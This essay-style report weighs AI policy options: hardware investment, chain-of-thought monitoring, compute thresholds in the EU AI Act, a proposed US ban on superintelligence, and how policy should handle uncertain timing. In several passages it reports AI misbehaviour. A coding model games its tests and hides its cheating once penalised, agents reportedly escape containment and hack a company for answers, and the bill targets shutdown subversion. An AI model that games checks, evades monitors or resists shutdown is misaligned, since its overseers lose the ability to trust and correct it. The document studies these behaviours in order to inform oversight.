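The boom in language models has also paid for things that other routes use. World Labs ran part of its model on AMD's chips and used AMD's software to speed it up (Tom's Hardware: *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion*). In September AMD agreed to buy the laboratory for $8.2 billion in shares (Lilly, 2026, *AMD To Buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs For $8.2B*). Nvidia, which has grown rich by selling chips to language-model developers, has invested in World Labs, AMI and Ineffable.

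On the other hand, Radical Ventures thinks new laboratories are now constrained mainly by the need for several years of guaranteed access to computing, rather than by money, and the leading companies want the same chips. Language models have made the hardware better for everyone but harder for small laboratories to get. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

### Safety work that depends on the design

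Some AI safety work assumes a particular design, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it acts, as current models do. A person or another model can then read the reasoning and look for signs of misbehaviour. In March 2025 researchers at OpenAI described a model that was learning to write code and sometimes cheated, for instance by making a program exit before it could fail its tests. A second model that read the first one's reasoning caught about 95% of these tricks, compared with about 60% for a monitor that saw only the first model's actions.

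Monitoring a model's chain of thought fails if the written reasoning becomes unreadable or misleading. When the OpenAI researchers penalised the model for thinking about cheating, it learned to leave such thoughts out and often cheated anyway. A change of design could be worse, because it might leave nothing to read, even for someone who had spent years learning to monitor chains of thought. In December 2024 researchers at Meta described a language model that reasons by passing lists of numbers back to itself instead of words. LeCun's JEPA makes predictions in abstract summaries, and Radical Ventures lists startups working on "energy-based" models, which score whole candidate solutions instead of writing them one token at a time.

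That isn't a reason to stop the work, because readable reasoning may be one of the best safeguards anyone has if the present route reaches human-level AI in a few years. The work is worth more to people who expect that route to succeed early than to those who agree with LeCun.

Tests of what a system can do are less tied to its design. Chollet made ARC before large language models became important. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a pattern, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new case. Researchers have since used the same puzzles to test programs that search through combinations of 100 to 200 basic operations, a small language model that retrains itself for each puzzle, and o3.

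A particular test becomes less useful over time, however. ARC has a harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, and Sarma and colleagues report that by February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored roughly 85% on it. They think the lasting investment is in people and institutions that can keep making new tests, hold some questions back and examine systems before release. The UK's AI Security Institute already does part of this work. If a JEPA system became the leading kind of AI, the institute would need new tests, but much of its expertise would still be useful.

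### Laws that count computing

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has extra duties, such as testing for dangerous behaviour and reporting serious incidents. This kind of rule is useful because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, and nobody has to agree on what intelligence is.

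The threshold becomes a worse measure of ability when the relationship between computing and ability changes. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which put it above the threshold. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third every year, a model as capable as GPT-4 would fall below the threshold within eight months and need less than a hundredth of it after five years. The threshold also leaves out the computing a finished model uses to think before answering, which gives o1 and its successors some of their ability.

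A new route could open a much larger gap. If a machine learned as efficiently as a person, it would need only 10²⁴ operations to reach human level, going by Cotra's lifetime figure. That is a tenth of the rule's threshold.

The Act allows for some of this, since the European Commission can change the threshold and can designate a model below it on other grounds, including the model's abilities and number of users. But to use that power, officials need evidence of what the model can do, so they still have to measure capabilities.

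### Laws that name a capability

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules. MeriTalk adds that it would prohibit certain dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands. Because a ban of this kind targets what a system can do rather than how it is built, it would apply equally to a language model, a world model and an emulated brain.

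The difficulty is knowing what is illegal. One definition in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in a wide variety of fields or tasks. That includes what most people would call AGI, as well as AI far beyond any person. But the definition doesn't specify which people the AI has to match, or in how many domains.

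Claude Fable 5.2 does at least as well as a professional on about 40% of a varied set of freelance projects. One lawyer could reasonably argue that it already meets the definition, and another that it is nowhere near. Sarma and colleagues note that a system which beats people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%. The full text of the bill may be more precise than the summary, but Sanders and Casar had not released it when they announced the bill, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

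Even a precise definition needs a reliable test. Companies now want high scores, and Sarma and colleagues report that Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 model on a public leaderboard. Under a ban, companies would want low scores. The definition also covers systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level, so testing a model as it stands would not be enough.

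Models may interfere with their own tests. Axios reports that during a safety exercise, over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment, hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide their cheating.

A developer knows how much computing it plans to use, but may not find out what a model can do until the model exists, when it may already have broken a ban on development. A law could reduce this problem by using the amount of computing to decide which projects officials inspect, and the model's capabilities to decide what happens next. It would still miss a dangerous system that took little computing to train, unless developers also had to report unexpected abilities.

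### Which policies need a date

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to separate policies that make sense whenever AGI arrives from those that assume a date. Their advice in outline is:

| Policy | When to act | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Technical expertise, testing and international forums | Now | They are useful whatever the date and the design |
| Support for research, talent and computing | Continuously | Results take years, and stopping and starting is costly |
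| Security measures | When a model shows a dangerous ability, with plans based on the shorter plausible dates | A model that can help design a pathogen is a concern before anyone sells it |
| Help for displaced workers | When jobs and wages change | Officials can observe the effects, but must build the system for delivering help beforehand |

They argue that strict safety requirements in the near future make sense only if AGI is close, and that waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it isn't. They want officials to say openly which dates a policy assumes and to decide in advance what would make them reconsider. One example they give of such a development is AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. The faster of METR's two trends reaches two weeks of work around the end of 2026, though only at a 50% success rate and on tidy tasks.

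They are wary of making the response automatic. AI has already passed professional examinations and outgrown tests meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. They think it is too hard to specify the right threshold or response in advance. They also admit that many of the preparations they recommend won't be ready if AGI arrives within one to four years.

### How much possibility justifies

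Sarma and colleagues think we should prepare for AGI the way American planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. On this view, once we judge AGI to be possible, we should start on whatever takes a long time to build, because being unprepared could do enormous harm. If AGI doesn't arrive until 2050, the government will have trained experts and built testing centres earlier than it needed to, but it can use them in the meantime.

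The case against acting on possibility alone is that "possible" covers both a one-in-two chance and a one-in-a-billion chance. Money spent on speculative dangers can't be spent on present ones. Rules written too early may burden startups more than large companies, and nobody can count the research they prevent. Sarma and colleagues, who present both sides, acknowledge that anyone can defend almost any expense by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

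In an invented example, a programme costs $500 million, takes five years and would prevent $100 billion of damage if it is ready when the capability arrives. At 5% interest, starting a year later saves $25 million. The delay does harm only if the capability arrives in the sixth year, when the programme would have been ready without the delay. Starting now is better if the chance of that is more than 1 in 4,000, or more than 1 in 40 if the programme would prevent only $1 billion of damage.

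Knowing that a capability is possible doesn't show that its yearly chance of arriving is above either figure. If that chance were 0.001%, it would be better to wait in both cases. But people today can also use forecasts. Davidson's estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, which ignores progress on every particular route, is equivalent to about 1 in 180 a year. That is high enough to justify starting the programme that prevents $100 billion of damage, but not the one that prevents $1 billion. To justify starting the second programme now, someone would have to argue that a particular route is working and is likely to produce the capability soon.
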